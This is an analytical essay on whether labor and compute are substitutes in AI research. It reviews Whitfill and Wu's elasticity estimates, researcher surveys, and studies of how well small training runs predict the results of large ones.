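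An economist with data only from the early stage would conclude that research labor and physical inputs are perfect substitutes, and that there is no limit to what research effort can achieve. More data from that stage would not correct the mistake.

The error could also go the other way. While researchers are expensive, companies have little reason to develop methods that use a thousand times as much labor per chip. Such methods might appear once AI labor is cheap, and σ would then be higher at extreme ratios than it is now.

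Either change in σ would greatly alter how much additional labor raises research effort. With equal weights and σ fixed at 0.7, multiplying labor by 1,000 raises effort 4.5-fold. If σ falls to 0.5 after the first tenfold increase in labor, effort rises only 3.3-fold. If σ instead rises to 1 at that point, effort rises 8.4-fold and can keep growing without limit as labor increases.

### What happens when 0.7 moves from factories to AI

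Many skeptical forecasts rely on a calculation that applies σ = 0.7, a value from manufacturing, to research labor and compute. With equal weights, this calculation gives the speed ceiling of 5.0 mentioned earlier.

The arithmetic is correct, but each step needs an assumption. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the calculation the same.

| Assumption | What could be true instead | New ceiling |
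|---|---|---|
| Researchers and compute combine like workers and machines | σ could be anything, including Whitfill and Wu's two estimates | From 1 (no speed-up) to no ceiling |
| A value for all manufacturing fits one company | One company behaves like one factory, with σ of 0.3–0.5 | 1.3–2.0 |
| σ is stable over time | It was 0.72 in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007 | 5.9 or 2.3 |
| Companies use only existing methods | New methods raise σ, for example to 0.85 | 51 |
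| σ is the same at every ratio of inputs | It changes to 0.5 or 1 after labor has grown tenfold | 3.3 or none |
| Labor and compute have equal weight | Compute has two thirds of the weight | 2.6 |
| Research labor needs no compute | Running AI researchers takes half the chips from experiments | 2.5 |
| The number of useful experiments is fixed | Better algorithms or better choices double the useful results per chip | 10 |

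The values for 1987 and 2007 both come from Oberfield and Raval, and switching from one to the other changes the ceiling by a factor of 2.6. The 2014 version of their paper reports that σ is substantially higher in less-developed countries. So even for capital and labor in factories, there is no single value of σ to use across periods and countries.

The first assumption matters most. Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in factories, because good researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. But it could also be lower, because a factory can often replace a missing machine with slower work by hand, while researchers who need a large training run could not practically replace it with hand calculation.

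The assumption about chips has no equivalent in manufacturing, because factory workers do not run on the machines they operate. "Unlimited labor with fixed compute" can describe real AI researchers only if they come to need extremely little compute, because they run on chips themselves.

### The case for borrowing a value anyway

Erdil and Barnett borrowed 0.7 because there was no good estimate from AI research, and a forecaster has to use some value. Leaving σ out of a model usually means implicitly setting it to 1, which also needs evidence.

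The factory data give this defense some support. Oberfield and Raval estimate σ separately for each manufacturing industry in 1987, and most of the estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These industries make very different products with very different equipment, yet capital and labor are complements in most of them. A value below 1 would therefore be a good guess for another manufacturing industry. The same guess for AI research should be less confident, because AI research differs from these industries much more than they differ from one another.

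Davidson also treats the estimates from other industries as a starting point, though a weak one, so he disagrees with Erdil and Barnett mainly about how far to move from them.

A forecaster who borrows a value should also carry its uncertainty through the calculation. Suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. With equal weights, the ceiling is either 5 or 512, but the midpoint of 0.8 gives 16, far from both. The midpoint works better for a limited increase in labor. With 100 times the labor, research effort rises 3.7-fold at σ = 0.7, 5.3-fold at 0.8, and 7.5-fold at 0.9. If the value for AI research is near the borrowed range, that range can support a rough forecast of the effect of the first hundredfold increase in labor, but not an estimate of the ceiling.

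## What company data and researcher surveys say about labor and compute

In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu published the first estimate of σ based on data from AI companies instead of factories. They got two values, 2.58 and about zero, which support opposite sides of the debate even though they come from the same companies and years. A September 2026 review of the evidence by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, listed no other estimate and called this one inconclusive.

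### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace labor with compute should have responded by using far more compute per employee, while one that cannot should have changed its mix very little. Whitfill and Wu measured this response at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of research compute and labor for the amount of research it wants to do. Together with the CES formula, this gives

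ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is a company's research compute in a given year, H is its staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the result. The elasticity σ is the slope of the line that best fits the data. At σ = 2.58, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. At σ = 0.5, it would use 1.4 times as much.

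When the input is total research compute, the slope is 2.58, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of 0.34. That would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If T is the compute a company uses for training, the number of such experiments it can run is proportional to K/T. A company whose training runs grow tenfold then needs ten times the research compute to run the same number. This adds a term to the equation:

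ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in this model, so Whitfill and Wu treat the result as zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments grew too.

### Where the numbers come from

AI companies publish little about their staff or chips, so Whitfill and Wu had to piece the data together.

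| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business data provider | Includes people who do no research |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by company and year | In a year without a major release, the previous year's figure repeats |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio comes from one company in one year |
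| Wages | Financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Much of it is estimation |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates for the chips each company probably used | Nobody outside the companies knows the exact mix of chips |

The regressions use 27 company-years, 11 of them from DeepMind. (The date ranges in the paper add up to only 25.) Both versions leave out AI labor, on the assumption that AI did no significant research work before 2025.

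Using total staff in place of researchers would not affect the estimate of σ if researchers were always the same share of staff, say 60%, because only the constant would change. But AI companies have hired many people to sell and support products since ChatGPT came out, so the share of researchers has probably fallen. If so, compute per researcher has risen faster than compute per employee, and the estimate of 2.58 is too low.

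### How one trend gives two answers

Suppose a company doubles its staff and uses 4.5 times as much training compute every year, while wages rise 1.5-fold relative to the price of compute. Suppose also that research compute is always one third of training compute. The staff and training compute figures are close to recent growth at leading companies, and the wage figure is a round number. The table shows what changes in a year.

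| | Total research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls by a third | Triples |
| Amount per employee | Rises 2.25-fold | Halves |
| Implied σ | 2.0 | 0.63 |

A near-frontier experiment triples in price because it needs 4.5 times as much compute, while each unit of compute costs two thirds as much as before. Ignoring signs, σ is the logarithm of the change in the amount per employee divided by the logarithm of the change in relative price. This gives ln 2.25/ln 1.5 = 2.0 for compute and ln 2/ln 3 = 0.63 for experiments.

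The company's budget is the same in both columns, and its spending on research compute rises 1.5-fold each year relative to its spending on staff. That growing share suggests that the input and labor are substitutes if the input is compute, which is getting cheaper, but complements if it is large experiments, which are getting more expensive. The choice of input therefore largely determines whether the estimate of σ is above or below 1. The right choice depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments, which budgets don't measure.

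### Training compute on both sides of the equation

This example gives a σ of 0.63 for experiments, well above Whitfill and Wu's −0.10. Part of the gap may come from how they built the data. Because they set K at one third of T, the left side of their equation, ln(K/H), equals ln T − ln H − ln 3. The right side also contains ln T. Subtracting ln T from both sides leaves

−ln H = σ·ln(w/r) − σ·ln T + constant

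Only the number of staff is left to explain, so in the experiments version Whitfill and Wu tested whether companies with the same training compute employ fewer people when labor is relatively expensive. They found almost no such effect.

The equation would fit closely even if the theory were wrong, because training compute appears on both sides and grew by several factors of ten over the period. The equation has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per employee. The compute version has an R² of 0.86.

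The model also implies that the two slopes are σ and 1 − σ, so they should sum to 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated them separately and reported only the slope on prices. If σ were −0.10 and the slopes summed to 1, staff numbers would have fallen as large experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Instead, staff numbers rose many times over, so the fitted slopes almost certainly don't sum to 1. A calculation that requires them to, like the one in the example, has to give a σ above zero to match the growth in staff.

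In an online version of their study, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the experiments version if they had to. They reasoned that if the compute version were right, adding training compute (T) to the equation should not change the slope on prices. This test is unreliable with their data because any error in T is also in K. Adding T lets the equation absorb that error, which pulls the slope toward zero even if the compute version is correct.

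### How much compute goes to research

Setting K at one third of T also means that the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to K/T, is the same every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate "badly wrong". The next table uses the growth rates from the example and changes only this assumption.

| Near-frontier experiments a company can run | σ for total research compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
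|---|---|---|
| Falls by a third each year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stays the same | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| Rises by half each year | 3.0 | 0.26 |

The two versions would agree exactly if the number of experiments fell by a third each year. Their disagreement therefore depends on a quantity that Whitfill and Wu assumed and did not measure.

The one-third ratio comes from press reports that put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the research bill, because OpenAI spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which doubles research compute to $2 billion. Because it is unclear where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development compute. It then used the size and length of the final training runs behind released models,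 along with chip prices, to estimate that those runs cost about $500 million. Roughly 90% of the total went to experiments and other research.

By that estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final training runs, rather than a third as much. Denain and Wu's estimates of spending shares at two Chinese companies imply that this ratio was about 3.4 at MiniMax and 7.1 at Z.ai.

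A change in the ratio over time would bias σ, whereas an error by the same factor every year would affect only the constant. There is some evidence that the ratio changed just after Whitfill and Wu's data end. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while its spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The number of experiments OpenAI could run at a given fraction of its newest model's size probably at least nearly doubled over that year.

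The compute figures are also far too low. A reader of the online version calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, compared with reported spending of at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that this does not affect σ as long as the factor by which compute is understated is unrelated to prices. That is a strong assumption for a decade in which prices and the way companies develop models both changed enormously.

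Better data exist for OpenAI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compiles a series of the company's compute spending from 2018 to 2025. With such a series, researchers don't have to work backward from released models, though they still have to divide the total between research and training.

### Prices, wages and four companies

Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with different data and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

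| | Company-years | σ for total research compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

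They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an estimate of 0.89 is below 1 and would make labor and compute weak complements. In the online discussion, Whitfill mentioned one reason to adjust the price of compute, which is that better algorithms let each chip do more research, so the effective price has fallen faster than rental rates. Adjusting only the price lowers σ, because the same shift toward compute then looks like a response to a larger price change. Adjusting the quantity of compute as well moves the estimate from 2.58 toward 1, but not past it. Either adjustment seems to weaken the case for strong substitution, as do the data from 2020 onward, which give an estimate too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

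The standard errors are probably too small because they depend on differences between only four companies. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors that allow for their doubts about the data, 0.66 for the compute version and 0.42 for the experiments version. With these, the 95% range for the compute version starts at 1.3, and the range for the experiments version reaches 0.72. So even if the experiments estimate is taken at face value, it does not rule out the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing.

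The last row of the table deals with simultaneity, which here means that prices affect what companies buy, but changes inside companies also affect prices. If researchers become better at using large amounts of compute, for example, companies will buy more compute per person and also pay researchers more. The data would then show high wages alongside high compute use even if companies never substituted between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore used local wages for skilled workers, over which a single AI company has little influence, to predict the relative price of labor. The results hardly changed, but in the experiments version local wages were a weak predictor by the usual statistical standard.

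Using local wages also does not remove the upward trend that most of these series share. Relative wages, compute per employee and model size all rose over the decade, and two rising series will usually appear closely related whether or not one causes the other.

The method also depends on companies choosing the cheapest mix of inputs. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would speed it up 1.18-fold. If so, the cheapest mix would have Anthropic spending about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's projected expenses for 2025 were $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including all salaries, so Anthropic would have spent at most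 about 0.7 times as much on researchers as on research compute. Either the guess is wrong or something keeps Anthropic from hiring to the point where an extra dollar adds as much progress when spent on researchers as on compute. Whitfill agreed that the cost of growing quickly and bulk discounts on chips could bias the estimate.

### What compute does to the returns to research

In an Epoch AI article on the need for experiments, Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to research, which must be above 1 for AI progress to accelerate without more compute. Using the number of published papers to measure research effort, they got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty was large, though the whole 90% range for language models was above 1.

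Counting papers misses ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models, for instance, use a technique called residual connections that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured research effort by OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022:

- Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year.
- Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year.
- Compute made up between 59% and 75% of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight.
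- Algorithmic efficiency, measured across the industry, grew about threefold a year.

With these weights, the combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts the returns to research at about 0.96. The true figure could be higher because this calculation leaves out academic research, where effort probably grew more slowly.

All these estimates describe a period in which compute and labor grew together. If compute stays fixed and σ is 1, only labor, which has a third of the weight, contributes to the feedback. The returns then fall to a third of their earlier value, or about 0.32 for OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill found that all their central estimates drop below 1. Eth and Davidson made a similar correction but only halved their estimates. Returns of 2.5, for example, would stay above 1 if halved but fall below 1 if divided by three.

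The threefold cut holds only at σ = 1, so estimates of the returns to research cannot replace an estimate of σ when compute is fixed.

### What researchers expect

Researchers at AI companies see the effects of scarce compute directly, and several groups have asked them about it. The samples are small, and the questions differ.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee joined their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take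 as the main constraint.

The CES formula can turn these guesses into values of σ. With equal weights and no penalty for duplicated work, 900 times the labor makes research twice as fast at σ = 0.5 and 20 times as fast at σ = 0.93, so every answer in that range would make labor and compute complements. But if researchers duplicate some of each other's work, with λ at 0.8, the answer of 20 requires a σ slightly above 1. The surveyed researchers were also estimating the pace of AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve more than 20 times as fast for overall progress to go 20 times as fast.

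Their reasons help explain the wide range. One said that experiments already wait for chips, so more labor would not help much. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so choosing experiments better could help a great deal. A third replied that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much they could improve. Forethought found all five through its professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

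*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on a larger set of interviews but gives less information about σ, because it did not ask how much faster research would go with more labor. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven mentioned compute as a limiting factor, and five mentioned data. Some of the 11 saw compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. One researcher at a leading company called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could judge their own work. The 11 mentions of compute show that it is a common concern but not how strong the bottleneck is.

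In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely effective compute was to start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups also considered a case in which an expert panel agrees that AI can replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought this acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

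This conditional question is close to a question about σ. If half of the growth in effective compute comes from software and hardware growth does not change, software must improve five times as fast to triple the total growth rate. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips for experiments, even unlimited labor could achieve that only if σ is about 0.7 or more. Forecasters who doubt the acceleration may think σ is lower, or they may expect companies to be slow to use the new AI researchers.

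Some models rely on such judgments for their inputs. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes estimates of how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute and speed up with unlimited coding labor. The 90% range for the speed-up runs from a factor of 2 to about 200. With equal weights on coding labor and compute, those limits correspond to σ values of 0.50 and 0.88. The model's central value for σ between the two inputs is 0.87, within Davidson's preferred range. This agreement is weak evidence, since the modelers say only some of their values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

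The model also treats coding separately from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. When compute is fixed, adding coding labor helps only up to a limit, which doesn't apply to better taste because it multiplies the value of every experiment. The modelers assume that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. If this division is right, no single σ describes research labor, and an estimate based on headcounts, like Whitfill and Wu's, mostly misses the contribution of taste.

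### Measuring σ directly

An experiment could avoid many of these problems. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Whitfill and Wu planned randomized trials of their own in 2025. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for such data, and they described three ways to get it:

1. Give teams random amounts of both research labor and experiment compute. This is the most direct method and the most expensive.
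2. Do the same with AI labor in place of human labor, which costs less.
3. Ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

The survey is the cheapest option, but doubling one input gives little information about σ. The table compares a doubling with larger changes, again with equal weights on labor and compute.

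| Change in inputs | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labor, same compute | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Ten times the labor, same compute | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Same labor, a tenth of the compute | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

To tell strong complements from strong substitutes, a manager would have to know whether doubling the staff would raise progress by 33% or 47%, and few people could judge that reliably. The question about doubling both inputs would show how much effort is lost when researchers duplicate each other's work, but it would not help estimate σ.

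A trial has the same difficulty. Suppose the output of similar teams typically varies by about 50%. To distinguish a σ of 0.7 from one of 2.58 by doubling labor, a company would need roughly 1,000 teams with extra labor and 1,000 without. With ten times the labor, about ten teams in each group would be enough. A company couldn't give many teams ten times as many human researchers, but it could give them ten times as many AI agents. The result would then apply to those agents, which may be worse than people at choosing experiments and so get less out of a fixed compute budget.

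Cutting compute may be easier than adding labor. With constant returns to scale, σ depends only on the ratio of labor to compute, so a trial with a tenth of the compute is as informative as one with ten times the labor. A company could run the smaller trial with its existing staff and would free up chips, although it would lose some research in the meantime.

Neither design would settle the matter if it used only small models, because the teams might find many improvements that stop working in a large training run. That would make σ look higher than it is for the research that companies care about. Ho and Whitfill point out that checking this takes enough compute for a training run at the largest scale, which only a few companies have.

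## Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

Whitfill and Wu give two estimates of σ, one for all research compute and one for near-frontier experiments. They cannot both be the right guide, and the choice between them depends on what small experiments can show. If runs on small models show which ideas will work in large ones, a company can use labor and better algorithms to make more progress with a fixed stock of chips. If only large runs give reliable results, the number of large runs limits progress however much labor the company has.

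Small experiments are a reliable guide to ideas that save the same fraction of compute at every model size. They mislead researchers into rejecting ideas that help only large models and adopting ones whose benefit fades as models grow. Researchers express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. With a gain of 2, the new method needs half as much compute for the same result.

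### How much past progress appeared only at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions this gain came from. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. These included its encoding of word order, the rescaling of signals between layers (normalization) and the method for adjusting its weights (the optimizer).

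Most single changes gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for three improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test brings the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

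The researchers then trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and Transformers with older components at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The two kinds of Transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the gain from the newer components hardly depends on scale. LSTMs improved more slowly. A modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. According to the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in a Transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4.

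The other scale-dependent improvement was a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which became known as "Chinchilla" scaling. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule saves only about 1% of compute in a run of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.4 at 10²² operations and 18 at 10²⁴. Kaplan's rule came from small models, where the mistake wasted almost no compute. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to details such as which parameters to count, so more careful small runs might have avoided it.

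The next table shows the estimated gains between 2012 and 2023 for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally well at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | About 3,360 |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, the study shows that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. The latest version of the study lowers the frontier figure to about 2.1-fold.

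The frontier figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to runs roughly 100,000 times as large as their own. If the difference between the slopes for LSTMs and Transformers is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total gain could range from 485 to about 36,000. They also tuned the LSTMs only a little, and better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers.

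Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook ideas whose benefits depend on scale, because these can look unimpressive in small tests. But their own final experiments, which took three days on eight older V100 chips, showed that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Researchers may therefore be able to detect an idea that helps only in large models by comparing small models of several sizes and looking at the trend. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design to test.

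### Sorting advances by their dependence on compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance "compute-independent" if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and "compute-dependent" if it helps little, or even does harm, at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute.

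They sorted seven advances in this way and estimated most of the gains from the original papers. They then tested five of the advances on versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the advance made training less efficient.

| Advance | Depends on compute? | Gain from published results | Test at 50 million | Test at 110 million |
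|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each word) | Yes | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (links each word to only some earlier words) | Yes | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Yes | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | No | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
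| Layer normalization | No | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (moves data within the chip more efficiently) | No | 1, but 2–4 times as fast | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three compute-independent advances together | No | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Josephson, a member of the group, wrote that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the published figures in the table give 86–89%, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%.

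The tests support this classification only weakly. The larger model is about twice the size of the smaller one, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run. The combined gain from the "independent" advances should have stayed roughly constant, but it fell by almost half from the smaller model to the larger one. The gains from sparse attention and multi-query attention rose with model size but never exceeded 1. The results for these two methods at 110 million parameters are also inconsistent, because both reached a lower error than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

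The Transformer and mixture of experts provide most of the claimed gain, but Gundlach and colleagues tested neither. Their upper figure for mixture of experts compares the chip-hours used to train two companies' models, which also differed in their chips and other methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts keeps growing with compute. The estimated gain is 7 for a run of 10²² operations in one study and 20 for a run of 10²⁰ in the other. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2, so they may have understated how much progress depends on scale.

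Even so, Sanderson and colleagues say that their labels describe where an advance helps most, and that researchers may first find a compute-dependent advance in a small run. The Transformer is an example. By their figures, the basic 2017 version matched or beat the best earlier system at translating English into French, using about a twentieth of the compute.

### When compute stops growing

Scale-dependent algorithms could also hold progress back after researchers have found them, because a company might lack the compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues show this with two formulas for AI capability, C, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. The usual formula is C = A·T, so algorithms that are ten times as good are worth as much as ten times the compute. The alternative, an extreme case of scale-dependence, is

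C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A catches up with T.

Suppose algorithms and compute both triple every year, until compute stops growing after year 2.

| Year | A | T | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
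| 3 | 27 | 9 | 243 | 81 |
| 4 | 81 | 9 | 729 | 81 |

The formulas agree as long as algorithms and compute grow together, so we cannot tell from those years' data which is right. Under the second formula, once compute stops growing, capability stays at T², or 81, however good the algorithms become. If the company then tripled its compute in year 4, capability would rise ninefold to 729, because the algorithms to use the new chips would already exist.

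This limit is separate from the shortage of experiments. Even if labor could replace experiments perfectly, AI researchers could raise only A, and raising A would no longer help once progress reached the limit. That might take a long time, though. If T were 100 times A when compute stopped growing, algorithms could still improve 100-fold before progress stalled.

Gundlach and colleagues' results fit neither formula. If C = A·T were right, algorithms would have improved equally fast at every scale, which they did not. The extreme formula predicts no progress at a small fixed scale once A has passed T, but the researchers found gains of about 1.5-fold a year at that scale.

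Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found large-scale methods only because compute was growing. A company that expects to train much larger models next year has good reason to look for methods that suit them. If its compute were fixed, it would gain nothing from such methods and could not check that they worked, so it would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent. Economists call this "directed technical change", meaning that inventors work on whatever is worthwhile given the resources they have.

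The incentive is plausible, but nobody knows how many good small-scale methods remain to be found. Academic researchers have had little compute for years, yet known progress at small scale has been slow. However, Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested methods that became standard in large models, so their study would have missed any that help only small ones.

Forethought's notes add that past rates could mislead in either direction. Each increase in compute may make new ideas workable, which researchers then gradually use up. AI researchers who arrived soon after a large increase would have many untested ideas and could make fast progress for a while without more chips.

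### A decade of scarcer large experiments

In his Forethought note, Davidson argued from history that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer for a decade without slowing algorithmic progress. At recent growth rates for training compute (about 4.5-fold a year) and the world's AI chips (about 3.3-fold), the number of these experiments the world can run falls by about a quarter each year. After ten years, less than a twentieth of the original number would be possible.

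The argument is weaker for a single company, whose budget for experiments may grow as fast as its largest run. It also assumes that the steady rise in measured efficiency reflects a steady flow of discoveries, which it might not. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of Transformer every year, with mixture of experts and ever more compute. Its algorithms seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, because the advantage of Transformers grows with scale, but they don't improve at all when compared with Transformers without mixture of experts. Discoveries could therefore have slowed as large experiments became scarcer, while older discoveries kept measured efficiency rising.

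The number of researchers also grew quickly during much of this period. If large experiments had become a tighter constraint, this growth could have masked some of the effect.

Josephson replies to Davidson that "small" experiments have become much larger. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small compared with the training run for GPT-4, but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. He suspects these mid-sized runs are large enough to reveal promising compute-dependent ideas. Training runs are growing 4.5-fold a year, so an experiment at 0.01% of the frontier today uses about as much compute as one at 1% of the frontier did three years ago.

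If an experiment's usefulness depends on its absolute size, useful experiments have become more plentiful, so Davidson's history provides little evidence about what happens when they become scarce. A company with fixed compute could still run experiments as large as today's, but it could make them larger only by running fewer.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Newer studies directly test how well small training runs predict the results of large ones. Most use scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers have often found these laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters.

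Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace most of the problem to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not see a scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate scaling law using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, and it also predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters.

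Lourie and colleagues then used their method to test whether normalization in Transformers should come before or after each layer's main calculation. The field had taken almost three years to settle on "before". They reached the same answer with about 1,500 small runs, which together used as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model. Planning and interpreting so many runs takes a lot of work, so abundant AI labor could make savings like this routine.

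The test was easier than real research because the researchers knew the accepted answer. One extrapolation of their scaling laws also predicted that "after" would eventually perform better in larger models, contrary to current practice. They preferred "before" because it did better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune.

Their numerical predictions worked for models up to about ten times as large as the ones they had trained. For larger models, small random errors made the forecasts diverge. If data grows in proportion to model size, a model a tenth as large needs 1% of the compute, which is Davidson's example of a near-frontier experiment. So if the same limit applied at the frontier, precise forecasts would still need near-frontier runs, and smaller runs would give only rougher guidance. Forecasts may extend further for a familiar method, as with OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4.

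Larger pilot runs give more precise forecasts. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the loss of larger ones, with an average error of 0.8–1.3%. By the Chinchilla formula, a 1% error in loss at 10²¹ operations corresponds to an error of about 25% in compute. Many improvements are smaller than that. The optimizer in *ARO* (2026) reduces compute by a factor of 1.1 to 1.15 compared with a strong rival, and this advantage stays roughly stable as models grow. Researchers can still detect such gains by testing both methods side by side, because much of the forecasting error is common to both.

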